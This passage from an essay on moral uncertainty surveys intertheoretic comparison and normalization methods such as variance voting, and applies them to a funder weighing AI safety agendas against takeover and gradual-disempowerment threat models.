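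Riedener proves a representation theorem that makes this general. Suppose that each theory's ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and so does the ranking of options in light of one's moral uncertainty. Suppose also that an option that is at least as good as another on every theory, and better on one, is better overall. Then we can choose a scale for each theory so that the overall ranking always puts the option with the higher expected value first. The exchange rate between two theories is whatever makes this work. (As with state-dependent utility, separating the credences from the values requires further comparisons, which a more elaborate theorem uses.)

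Hedden objects that the theorem derives the exchange rate from verdicts about what to do, when people want a rule that derives those verdicts from their credences in moral theories. Hedden reports having hardly any intuitions about what morally uncertain people ought to do, except perhaps in extreme cases, and suspects that most readers have hardly any either.

Riedener thinks that extreme cases are enough to refute complete scepticism. Suppose somebody has 99% credence in a theory that counts the welfare of all animals and 1% in one that counts only human welfare. They can spare a million mammals a lifetime of torture by giving one person a hangnail, and clearly they should. If so, the theories can be compared at least roughly, since the hangnail can't matter more than 99 times as much on the human-only theory as all that torture does on the other. But this rules out only absurd exchange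 rates, and a funder needs a much more precise comparison.

To narrow the range, Riedener appeals to general rules for forming beliefs. Other things being equal, we should prefer simpler beliefs, change our beliefs as little as new evidence allows, and prefer beliefs that support one another. Suppose someone has always valued only pleasure and now sees an argument for valuing beauty too. They have no reason to revise their opinion of pleasure, so its value should be the same on both theories. Riedener calls the view constructivism because, on this view, the correct comparison is the result of following these rules well and doesn't describe any further fact about value.

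The rules can conflict. In one of Riedener's examples, someone who has always believed that only pleasure matters begins to suspect that the good lies in acts such as keeping promises, helping people and not harming them. Helping is good under both theories, so the simplest comparison would give it the same value under each. But if helping is a minor good under the new theory, breaking promises then becomes enormously bad, a radical change for someone who thought it harmless in itself. The best comparison also depends on how the person explains their past error. They probably underestimated harm if they mistook the badness of harming for a mere rule of conduct, but they probably overestimated the value of helping if they idolized generosity because they had received little of it as a child.

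Two people with the same credences in the same theories can therefore be right to compare those theories differently if they started from different beliefs. Riedener accepts this and replies that every standard account of rational belief leaves some room for different starting points. An organization that pools its staff's judgments would have to apply the same rules again from a neutral position. Riedener thinks it can, although the result may depend on whose past errors it tries to explain.

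### Doing without theories

Jennifer Carr has proposed avoiding the problem by assigning credences to statements about the options instead of to whole theories. A person might think it 70% likely that eating fish is fine, 20% likely that it is somewhat wrong and 10% likely that it is monstrous. The person defines these possibilities in relation to one another, so they are on one scale and the person doesn't have to translate between theories.

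*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) responds that leaving out the theories doesn't by itself provide a common unit. Suppose a man who wants to know whether he may eat fish finds two tables of values, one by Peter Singer and one by W. D. Ross. He can forget the theories behind them and assign his credences to the tables, but he has no reason to think a 5 in one table means the same as a 5 in the other.

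Carr's method works better when the doubt comes from a person's own conflicting intuitions. Aboodi imagines a woman who is drawn to the idea that animal suffering hardly matters but suspects that it is a prejudice. Assuming the idea is right, she values eating a fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. She then assumes the idea is wrong and keeps the same unit. Avoiding the fish is still −1, since she sees no reason for that to change, but eating it is now −6. With equal credences, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she doesn't eat it. Aboodi adds that the comparison would be just as justified if she thought of the two assumptions as theories. The comparison works because she assigned all the values herself in the same unit.

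### Carr's hard problem

Everything discussed so far belongs to what Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, calls the "easy problem" of whether the choiceworthiness assigned by one theory can be compared with that assigned by another. The hard problem is to find a decision theory for people who are uncertain between cardinal theories, which imply how much better one option is than another, and merely ordinal theories, which imply only which is better. Anyone with any credence in a merely ordinal theory can't maximize expected choiceworthiness, because that requires averaging amounts of choiceworthiness and an ordinal theory gives only a ranking.

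Treating every theory as a ranking, as in an election, discards what the cardinal theories imply about how much better one outcome is than another. Assigning evenly spaced numbers to an ordinal theory's ranks adds differences in size that the theory doesn't contain. For example, ranking flourishing above disempowerment and disempowerment above extinction doesn't imply that disempowerment is half as bad as extinction.

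Carr doubts that any credible theory is merely ordinal, ranking options without implying how much better one is than another. Donating $4,999 to a malaria charity is slightly worse than donating $5,000, and bombing a school is much worse than either, but a ranking alone doesn't include the difference between "slightly" and "much". More plausibly, some theories imply only imprecise sizes for these differences in value. Carr therefore represents such a theory by a set of value functions instead of one, much as the best answer to "What is Chile's latitude?" is a range.

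Another difficulty arises when two theories are both imprecise. Suppose two equally likely theories each leave an option's value open between a low reading of 0 and a high reading of 4. If the high readings belong together, the option's expected value is either 0 or 4. If each theory's high reading belongs with the other's low one, the expected value is always 2. A rival option worth 1 on both theories is defensible in the first case and clearly worse in the second. Neither theory alone determines how to pair the readings. Carr suggests returning to statements about the options, which people can define in relation to one another even when the values are imprecise.

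### Two moral views about AI outcomes

The funder in the example may face a problem like Clara's or one like Hudson's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 0 and extinction −100 on both an impartial welfare view and a view that places high value on self-government. Comfortable disempowerment is worth −5 on the welfare view and −80 on the self-government view. If takeover means extinction and every point of influence matters equally, k is 0.05 on the welfare view, which favors agenda A (alignment research), and 0.8 on the self-government view, which favors agenda B (institutional safeguards).

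If we assume that the two views agree about how bad extinction is, we can keep these numbers. If we assume instead that they agree about disempowerment, we have to multiply the welfare view's numbers by 16, which puts disempowerment at −80 and extinction at −1,600. Both versions represent the same two views. A funder with a credence of 0.8 in the self-government view gets a k of 0.65 under the first assumption and should choose agenda C (monitoring), but gets a k of 0.2 under the second and should choose agenda A.

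Using Riedener's theorem, the funder could try to choose an assumption by asking how confident they would have to be in the self-government view to prefer preventing two percentage points of disempowerment risk over one point of extinction risk. An answer of 60% implies that the views agree on how bad extinction is, and 96% implies that they agree on how bad disempowerment is. If the funder has no idea, as Hedden would expect, they can't use the theorem to choose.

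Carr's proposal doesn't choose between the assumptions either. A funder with conflicting intuitions could fix a unit, such as a hundredth of how bad extinction would be if only welfare matters, and use it for both views. But an organization whose staff hold opposing views and have each filled in their own spreadsheet is in the position of the man with two tables. Two entries of −100 for extinction may not be on the same scale.

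Tarsney's approach gives more guidance, because applying it involves working out what those entries consist of. One possibility is that the self-government view counts welfare exactly as the welfare view does and adds self-government as a further good. Both catastrophes eliminate all of that further good, so they differ only in welfare, and the difference between them should be the same size on both views. That difference is 95 on the welfare view and 20 on the self-government view. To make them equal, we multiply the self-government view's values by 4.75, which puts extinction at −475 and disempowerment at −380. Self-government is then worth 375, and the two views still assign different values to each catastrophe taken alone.

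Alternatively, the self-government view may add no new good but hold that comfort is worth little to people who have no say in their future. A flourishing future is then worth the same 100 on both views. Comfortable disempowerment preserves 95 of this on the welfare view and only 20 on the self-government view. This reasoning supports agreement between the two views about how much extinction would lose.

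I can find no such reasoning for agreement about disempowerment.

It would mean that a flourishing future is worth 1,600 if only welfare matters and 100 if self-government matters too, even though its welfare is the same in both cases.

The table gives k, and the agenda it favors, for each way of aligning the views.

| Credence in the self-government view | Views agree about extinction | Views agree about disempowerment | Views agree about the difference between the two |
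|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 (A) | 0.09 (A) | 0.67 (C) |
| 0.8 | 0.65 (C) | 0.20 (A) | 0.76 (B) |
| 0.95 | 0.76 (B) | 0.46 (A) | 0.79 (B) |

Riedener's rules for forming beliefs don't clearly favor either of the two defensible alignments. A funder who has always held the welfare view could keep every belief about welfare and add self-government as a new good. But they would then have to accept that they might have overlooked a good worth 375, nearly four times as much as everything they had valued before. Concluding that they had overrated comfort without freedom might be a smaller change. The choice could depend on how the funder explains the error. Someone who has always lived in a democracy might never have noticed what self-government added to their life, which supports treating it as a new good.

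Shared content narrows the options even without that decision, as it does for Simone. On the self-government view, a flourishing future should be worth at least as much as on the welfare view, and comfortable disempowerment no more, both measured from extinction. The multiplier for the self-government view is then between 1 and 4.75. With equal credence in the two views, k is between about 0.43 and 0.67, so agenda A is best if the multiplier is below 2.75 and agenda C is best if it is above. Agenda B is never best, so the funder can rule it out, but can't choose between A and C without deciding why self-government matters.

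This depends on the self-government view giving welfare some value of its own. If self-government were the only good, the two views would have no value in common, and the funder would face Hudson's case again unless they also had some credence in a mixed view. MacAskill, who defends weighting moral theories by our credence in them, warns that people can reasonably endorse several different comparisons between theories, so moral uncertainty doesn't directly yield practical conclusions. Here, two reasonable comparisons lead a funder with equal credences to different agendas.

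## Variance voting and other normalization rules

When the content of two moral theories doesn't settle how they compare, a funder can use a normalization rule. The rule measures how spread out each theory's values are, rescales the theories so that they all have the same spread, and then adds up the values, weighted by credence. It ignores why a theory values what it does, so the theories don't need to share any principle. It gives an answer even in Hudson's case, where one theory values only pleasure and the other only self-realization. But there are several ways to measure spread, and they can lead to different choices.

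### Four measures of spread

Ted Lockhart proposed the simplest rule, range normalization, in 2000. In each decision, it treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. *Moral Uncertainty* compares it to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Lockhart defended the rule as fair to competing theories, much as an election counts each ballot equally however strongly the voter feels.

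Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that choosing the range is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalize the distance from the average option to the best one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some rules are better than others and add three of their own.

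Variance normalization equalizes the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and the rule replaces each value v with

(v − mean) / standard deviation.

Statisticians call the result a z-score and use it to compare quantities in different units. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect which option wins, for the same reason that the zero point doesn't, so only dividing by the standard deviation matters. Variance voting chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of these normalized values.

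Another rule equalizes the average distance between the options and the median option (the mean absolute deviation from the median). The last rule equalizes the average distance between two options picked at random (the mean absolute difference). A theory that ranks all the options equally has no spread to equalize, so it keeps its original values, which can't affect the choice.

Suppose there are 100 options. A two-level theory gives half of them a value of 1 and the other half −1, as it might if all that mattered was whether an act violated somebody's rights. An outlier theory gives one option a value of 1, another −1, and the other 98 a value of 0.

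| Measure of spread | Two-level theory | Outlier theory | Multiplier for the outlier theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |

The last column gives the factor by which we multiply the outlier theory's values so that both theories have the same spread. The range depends only on the best and worst options, so normalizing by it leaves both theories unchanged.

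Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think range normalization gives two-level theories far too much influence. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under range normalization, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as a fall from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Saving her family is worth only a tiny fraction of that scale, so she has to tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%. The other three rules reduce the problem by shrinking the range of a theory that puts most options at its extremes.

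Normalizing by the distance from the mean to the best option, which Sepielli mentions, fails in a different way. Suppose one theory gives 99 options a value of 0 and the last option −1, while a second theory gives the same 99 options 0 and the last option 1. The distance is 0.01 for the first theory and 0.99 for the second. Equalizing the distances would give the first theory 99 times as much weight as the second, although they differ only in the sign of the last option's value.

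Examples like these don't show which of the three new rules is best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no clear intuitions about that, so they look for a more general argument.

### Equal say

Their standard is the principle of equal say. If a person has equal credence in two theories, the theories should in some sense have equal influence over that person's decisions. The principle is meant to prevent a rescaling from favoring one theory. This happens, for example, when we put average and total utilitarianism on one scale by assuming they agree about worlds with a single inhabitant.

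Variance voting also protects against fanaticism, where a very unlikely theory determines nearly every decision because nearly everything is enormously important on that theory. Suppose somebody has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a theory on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If the theories agree about the value of a life, which seems a natural assumption, then a lie is in expectation about as bad as the loss of 10^94 lives, and the person shouldn't lie even to save everyone on Earth. So a comparison based on shared content can be reasonable and still lead to a conclusion that few people would accept.

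A critic can reply that we owe fairness only to people, so if a theory implies that a decision matters little, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They agree that equal say is relevant when no true comparison exists, or when acting on the true comparison would be fanatical.

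### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make "equal say" precise by starting with a uniform theory, which gives every option the same value and so never influences a decision. The further a theory is from uniform, the more say it has.

With two options, we can draw each theory as a point on a graph, with the value of one option on the horizontal axis and the value of the other on the vertical axis. The uniform theories, which value both options equally, form a diagonal line. Theories at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1) are about 3.5, 0.7 and 2.1 from the diagonal. Their standard deviations are 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are in the same proportions. For any finite number of options, a theory's distance from uniform is proportional to its standard deviation, so putting every theory at the same distance gives them all the same variance.

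The result depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead add up the distances along each axis, the same argument leads to normalizing by deviation from the median. If we count only the largest of those distances, it leads to range normalization. The argument supports variance most naturally, because straight-line distance is the only one of these measures that treats all directions alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that it isn't obviously the right choice.

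The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election when every way the others could vote is equally likely. The analogous question is how much difference it makes to add a tiny amount of credence to one theory when we know nothing about a person's credences or the decisions ahead.

Suppose the values of two options differ by d on that theory. The chance that the extra credence reverses the choice between them is proportional to d. If every theory should have the same chance of changing a decision, the average d has to be the same for all of them, which is the rule based on the mean absolute difference. But some reversals matter more than others. For a utilitarian, getting the right answer about a pinprick is much less important than getting the right answer about a million deaths. The gain from a reversal is d, so the expected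 gain is proportional to d × d. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected gain means equalizing the variance. (The gain has to be in normalized units, which is why the proof requires the same normalization for making decisions and for measuring influence.)

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to count the size of the gain as well as its probability. Variance is also the only rule that both arguments support, so they tentatively conclude that it is the best of the statistical rules. The proof about voting power assumes a great deal of ignorance, including that the appearance of one option in a decision is no evidence about which others will appear. More importantly, the arguments only show which rule gives theories equal say, so they don't help somebody who thinks one theory really does have more at stake.

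### The weight of each option

A theory's variance also depends on which options we include. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which one theory values four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another values them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Suppose the last option turns out to be two options that don't differ in any way that matters morally, like flicking a switch to the left or to the right. Counting it twice raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. Equalizing them would then shrink the second theory's values relative to the first's, so the second theory would lose influence for no good reason.

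A measure fixes this by giving each option a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If an option splits in two, its weight is divided between the two, and the variance stays the same. With a measure, variance normalization can also rescale theories that have no best or worst option, provided extreme values are rare enough. Total utilitarianism is one such theory, because on it more happy lives always make the world better. Range normalization can't rescale these theories.

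However, somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine which agenda is best. For the funder with equal credence in the welfare view (0, −5 and −100 for flourishing, comfortable disempowerment and extinction) and the self-government view (0, −80 and −100), the best agenda changes from A (alignment research) to C (monitoring) when the multiplier for the self-government view passes 2.75.

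If the three outcomes have equal weight, the standard deviations are about 46.0 for the welfare view and 43.2 for the self-government view. The multiplier is 46.0 / 43.2, or about 1.06, which gives k = 0.44 and favors A. If flourishing instead has a weight of only 1% and the two catastrophes share the rest equally, the standard deviation is 47.5 for the welfare view but only 13.4 for the self-government view, which values the two catastrophes almost equally. The multiplier rises to about 3.55, k is 0.64 and C is best. Variance normalization therefore requires deciding how much weight a flourishing future should have instead of why self-government matters, and that isn't obviously easier.

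### Narrow and broad normalization

A narrow rule, such as Lockhart's, normalizes over the options available in the current decision. A broad rule normalizes once, over all the options a person might ever face.

Narrow rules can make a person's choices cyclic. Suppose someone divides their credence among three theories, which value options X, Y and Z as follows.

| Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
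| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, the only statistical fact about a theory is which one it ranks higher, so every narrow rule picks the option that theories with more than half of the credence rank higher. Y therefore beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

If all three options are available, the theories already have the same variance and the totals are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, so the person should choose Z. But if Y becomes unavailable, they should switch to X, although nothing about X or Z has changed. Sepielli raises a similar objection to Lockhart's rule, which makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available.

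Narrow rules also can't account for some decisions mattering more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a small lie may be unimportant for a utilitarian and very important for a Kantian, but a narrow rule gives both theories the same spread in that decision, as it does in every other.

Broad rules avoid both problems, but they are hard to apply. To normalize a value, we need to know roughly where it lies among the values of all possible options, and we usually have very little idea. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest averaging the variance over all the sets of options a person might face, weighted by the person's fundamental prior, which is the set of credences they would have before any evidence. Using current credences would change the exchange rate between theories whenever the person learned something about their future options. Nobody can write down a fundamental prior over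 every possible option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that their rule describes which choice is correct, and that finding a practical method is a separate problem.

They prefer broad rules for these reasons. *Moral Uncertainty*, which MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote, tentatively prefers narrow ones, mainly because people can use them. It treats variance voting only as a way to decide when theories can't be compared, so it doesn't accept that a narrow rule misrepresents what is at stake. A funder can calculate the variance over three agendas, but the result could change when someone proposes a fourth.

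### What a normalization claims

People can use the same formula while meaning different things by it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three readings and don't choose among them.

On one reading, the normalized scales show how the theories actually compare. If so, when variance normalization and comparisons based on shared content give different results, at most one of them can be right.

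On a more modest reading, people should use the normalized scales to make decisions even if the true comparison is different. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to the case of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so intense that they would outweigh everyone else's. A society could accept that the preferences really are that intense and still refuse to let one person decide everything. Likewise, a funder could believe a theory has enormous stakes and deliberately reduce its influence.

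The remaining reading is that no true comparison exists, but the rule is still a fair way to decide. *Moral Uncertainty* adopts this reading, so theories that already share a scale keep that scale. We calculate a single variance for all their values together and rescale them as a group. Normalizing each theory separately would throw away what we know about how they compare.

When people are uncertain about both facts and values, it also matters whether they normalize before or after averaging over the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* reports an example from Tarsney. Suppose that one theory, with a credence of 4/9, values three options at 20, 10 and 0. Another theory agrees if a certain fact holds (2/9) but values them at 0, 10 and 20 if it doesn't (3/9). Averaging over the fact gives the second theory values of 8, 10 and 12. Normalizing at this point makes these small differences as large as the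 first theory's, and the last option wins. But if the person then rules out the fact, the first option wins, although ruling it out removed a reason to choose that option. To avoid this, the book tentatively recommends normalizing each theory's values for outcomes before averaging over the facts. In this example, the first option then wins both before and after the fact is ruled out.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

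Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that narrow rules face a more serious problem when people expect their moral credences to change.

Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. A philosopher is about to publish an argument that will raise one credence to 0.6 and lower the other to 0.4, and the argument is equally likely to support either theory. The person will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

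Since there are only two options, range and variance normalization both favor whichever theory has more credence. The person will therefore take the bold option whatever the argument turns out to be. Now suppose that the first theory is true. Given that, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the expected value of the person's plan is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4,

which is less than the 4 they would get by always taking the safe option. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. So the person knows in advance that following the rule is worse than playing safe on both theories. Gustafsson never has to compare the theories to show this, because each calculation uses only one theory's values. The result is the same whenever the argument shifts the credences by less than 0.25.

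A more complex version avoids having the argument also determine what is at stake, which may seem artificial. Instead, a coin toss determines which theory favors the bold option. The safe option is worth 6 on both theories, and the bold one is worth 7 on the theory that favors it and 1 on the other. Following the rule means choosing the bold option only when the more credible theory favors it. With the same credences, this plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option.

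The person could avoid the problem by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no reason why a plan's value at the start should govern later choices.

A broad rule with fixed weights also avoids the problem, because it gives the theories the same exchange rate in every decision. The rule needs the weights because the variance is otherwise undefined for theories such as total utilitarianism. Gustafsson objects that the weights make what a conscientious person should do today depend, implausibly, on credences they had before they knew anything. Gustafsson also cites the economist Marcus Pivato's criticism that the proponents never justify the weights and need them only to make the rule work.

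Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value with a fixed exchange rate may still be the best approach, even if the rate is arbitrary. Someone who values a unit on each theory equally takes the safe option both times. Someone who values a unit on the first theory as much as three on the second takes the bold option only when the argument supports the first theory. Compared with always taking the safe option, this does better on the first theory, with an expected value of 4.6, but worse on the second. This gives a funder a reason to choose a value of k and keep it, rather than recalculate it from the proposals in each funding round.

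### A safe future or a chance at the best one

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply several methods to one choice about the long-term future. They imagine somebody who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views. The first, the unbounded view, sets no limit on how good or bad the universe could be. The second limits value in both directions, and the third has the same upper limit as the second but no lower limit.

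The choice is between a safety-focused option and an upside-focused option. The safety-focused option will probably lead to a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely on Earth or beyond. The upside-focused option has a much better chance of producing the best feasible future, but also a higher risk of extinction and a 10% risk of the worst feasible future.

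| Outcome | Unbounded view | View bounded above and below | View bounded above only | Chance under safety-focused option | Chance under upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

The simplest method is to use these numbers as they are, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. The safety-focused option is then worth about 0.05 on the unbounded view and 0.77 on each of the others, an average of 0.53. The upside-focused option is worth 0.6 on two of the views, but on the view with no lower limit, a 10% chance of −10,000 brings it down to −999.3. Its average is therefore about −333, which is far worse than extinction.

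Forethought considers this method implausible because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this made the best feasible future enormously better. Because the method fixes that future's value at 1, the discovery would have cut the value of any particular improvement on that view to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be absurd for the view to stop mattering because of a discovery about the universe's size.

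The pairwise method compares the views two at a time, using what they have in common. On both the unbounded view and the view with no lower limit, the badness of suffering is proportional to its amount, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. The unbounded view gives that future −1, so we multiply its values by 10,000 to match the other view's −10,000. The two bounded views give the same values to futures better than extinction, so their numbers stay the same. The averages are now about 167.5 for the safety-focused option and 1,667 for the upside-focused one, which reverses the ranking.

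With variance normalization, Forethought finds the safety-focused option slightly ahead. The order depends on the weight given to each outcome. If all four have equal weight, the upside-focused option leads by 0.46 to 0.35, measured relative to extinction. If the worst future has a weight of 1% and the others 33% each, the safety-focused option leads by 0.59 to 0.51. Giving the worst future less weight increases the influence of the view that assigns it the lowest value, because that view then has a smaller standard deviation and we divide its values by a smaller number.

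Forethought calls comparisons between moral theories "very thorny" and doesn't draw strong conclusions from the example. It does suggest that the choice of method can change which option is best, and that the unbounded view should usually count for more than the others when all the options are better than extinction. On both the variance and pairwise methods, it finds a larger gap between extinction and the best feasible future on the unbounded view than on either bounded view.

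For variance, however, this also depends on the weights. It is true if the four outcomes have equal weight, but if the worst future has a weight of 1% and the others 33% each, the gap is 2.05 standard deviations on the unbounded view and 2.18 on the view bounded in both directions. Another possible objection, which Forethought mentions, is that the unbounded view has most at stake in possible worlds where people could create far more value than they could in ours. If each view has a fixed amount of influence to spread across all the worlds that might be actual, nearly all of the unbounded view's influence should go to those worlds, leaving very little for this one.

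## Applying variance voting to threat models

With a normalization rule, the funder would not have to work out k, because the rule calculates an exchange rate from the scores alone. Its proponents designed it for moral theories, but the arithmetic works equally well on threat models. The funder treats fast takeover and gradual disempowerment as two theories that each score the available agendas, and rescales their scores to have the same spread. This application and the calculations below that use the three agendas, including the tests of the two-stage method at the end, are original analysis, not published results.

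### The exchange rate that the spreads imply

Let s_T be the spread of the agendas' scores against takeover and s_D the spread of their scores against disempowerment. An agenda with scores v_T and v_D then has a normalized total of

0.6 × v_T / s_T + 0.4 × v_D / s_D.

Multiplying every total by s_T doesn't change the ranking, and it gives

0.6 × v_T + 0.4 × (s_T / s_D) × v_D.

This is the funder's original formula with k replaced by s_T / s_D. So a narrow rule, which depends only on the agendas on offer, sets k to the ratio of the two spreads.

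Agendas A (alignment research), B (institutional safeguards) and C (monitoring) score 4, 0 and 2 against takeover, a range of 4. Against disempowerment they score 1, 10 and 6, a range of 9. Range normalization sets k to the ratio of these ranges, 4/9, or about 0.44. The standard deviations are 1.63 and 3.68, so variance normalization also sets k to about 0.44. A is best whenever k is below 0.6, so it is best under both rules.

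If takeover means extinction and every point of influence matters equally, a k of 0.44 implies that a future without human influence is worth 0.56 on the scale from extinction to flourishing. That value comes entirely from how much the three proposals differ on each measure, not from anyone's judgment of how good such a future would be.

### Adding agendas that nobody should fund

Suppose two teams each propose to give citizens AI delegates that represent their interests. Either project would raise the probability of takeover by one point, because it puts more capable systems into use, but would preserve 5 points of influence, so it scores −1 and 5. Monitoring scores 2 and 6, which is better on both measures, so no funder should choose the delegates at any value of k. A more reckless version of the project scores −4 and 5.

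| Agendas added to A, B and C | k from the range | Choice | k from the variance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | A | 0.44 | A |
| Two that each score −1 and 5 | 0.56 | A | 0.68 | C |
| One that scores −4 and 5 | 0.89 | B | 0.92 | B |

The new proposals increase the spread of the takeover scores, so the rules shrink those scores more than before. Under variance normalization, the two scores of 5 also reduce the spread of the disempowerment scores, because they are close to the average. Help against disempowerment therefore counts for more, although nothing about A, B, C or either catastrophe has changed.

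The choice also depends on how many teams offer the same project. With one delegate project scoring −1 and 5, variance normalization gives a k just below 0.6 and still chooses A. A second identical project changes the choice to C, and by the fourth it is B. Weighting the options, the usual remedy for double counting, works when somebody describes one option as two. Two teams offering the same project are a real duplicate, and Gustafsson points out that weighting doesn't work for those, because the original and the duplicate together have a higher prior probability than the original alone.

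Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found the same problem when they trained simple AI agents to use variance voting. In their grid world, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. The agent divides its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes. The agent diverted the trolley in many versions of the scenario until Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, with a value of −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. Neither theory favors pressing the button, but in many cases the agent no longer diverted the trolley. The button had increased the utilitarian theory's variance more than the deontological theory's, so the utilitarian objection to letting several people die counted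 for less.

Deleting every option that is worse than another on every theory would not reliably solve the problem. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that a third theory with a tiny credence might favor doomsday, which would bring the button back. The funder has the same difficulty even without a third threat model. An agenda scoring −4 and 10.1 is slightly better than B against disempowerment, so it survives the deletion. It beats B only if k is above 60, but adding it raises k from 0.44 to 0.79 under variance normalization and changes the choice from A to B. The funder could dismiss values of k above 60 as absurd, but that would require a judgment about how the two harms compare, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

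Ecoffet and Lehman connect the problem to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a voting rule involves no chance, never picks an option that every theory ranks below another, and never changes its choice between two options because of a third. Arrow showed that such a rule must let a single theory decide everything. Variance voting meets the condition about unanimous rankings and gives up the one about third options. (A fixed k can meet both without giving one threat model all the power, because it uses information that Arrow's framework excludes, namely how the units compare.)

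They also tested a rule that gives each theory a limited number of votes to allocate freely. The doomsday button made no difference to this rule. But when the agent faced only one decision, it always chose the option ranked first by the theory with more credence, however little was at stake under that theory, and it almost never chose a compromise. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the funder would presumably always choose A and never C.

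*Moral Uncertainty* leaves open how serious it is that removing an option can change the choice among those that remain. People dislike this in elections partly because it rewards tactical voting, and the book answers that theories aren't agents, so they can't misreport their rankings. But people propose the options, and someone who wants B funded could submit the reckless delegate project, expecting the funder to reject it, because adding it would make B win.

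### Losing information about stakes

A broad rule with fixed weights would stop new proposals from changing k. But applying normalization to threat models has a more basic fault that doesn't depend on which agendas are available.

Suppose new research shows that takeover is almost intractable, so every agenda reduces its probability by only a hundredth as much as the funder thought. A now removes 0.04 points of takeover probability, C removes 0.02 and B still removes none. The credence in fast takeover remains 0.6, because the research was about what money can achieve, not which danger is real. If the true k is 0.5, the expected values change as follows.

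| Agenda | Original scores | Takeover scores divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A: alignment research | **2.60** | 0.22 |
| B: institutional safeguards | 2.00 | **2.00** |
| C: monitoring of AI systems | 2.40 | 1.21 |

The best agenda changes from A to B, but variance voting still chooses A. Dividing the takeover scores by 100 also divides their standard deviation by 100, so the normalized scores don't change. The implied k falls from 0.44 to 0.0044, which would make removing one point of takeover probability worth about 225 points of influence, more than the 100 points people have to lose.

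The rule is equally insensitive to increases in value. If B preserved 50 points of influence instead of 10, A would still win under both range and variance normalization, because the larger score also increases the spread that the rule divides by.

The result of variance voting can also change abruptly when a threat model's scores go from no spread to a tiny spread. If no agenda had any effect on takeover, the takeover scores would have no spread, that threat model would drop out of the calculation, and B would win. If A instead reduced takeover risk by a billionth of a percentage point and C by half as much, takeover would regain its full influence and A would win.

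A broad rule doesn't avoid this if takeover is hard to prevent by any means, because the spread over all possible agendas would shrink along with the spread over these three. Normalizing over futures instead of agendas removes the dependence on tractability but can still hide differences in the stakes. Suppose the funder lists flourishing and extinction as the possible futures under fast takeover, and flourishing and disempowerment under gradual disempowerment. Giving both lists the same range makes disempowerment as bad as extinction. Then k is 1 and B wins, whatever the funder thinks of life without influence.

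### Whether a factual hypothesis is owed equal say

For moral theories, losing information about stakes may be acceptable or even desirable. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends giving theories equal say partly because this protects against fanaticism, in which an unlikely theory decides everything because it assigns enormous values. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) add the democratic argument that society is unlikely to trust a machine that ignores a moral view most people hold.

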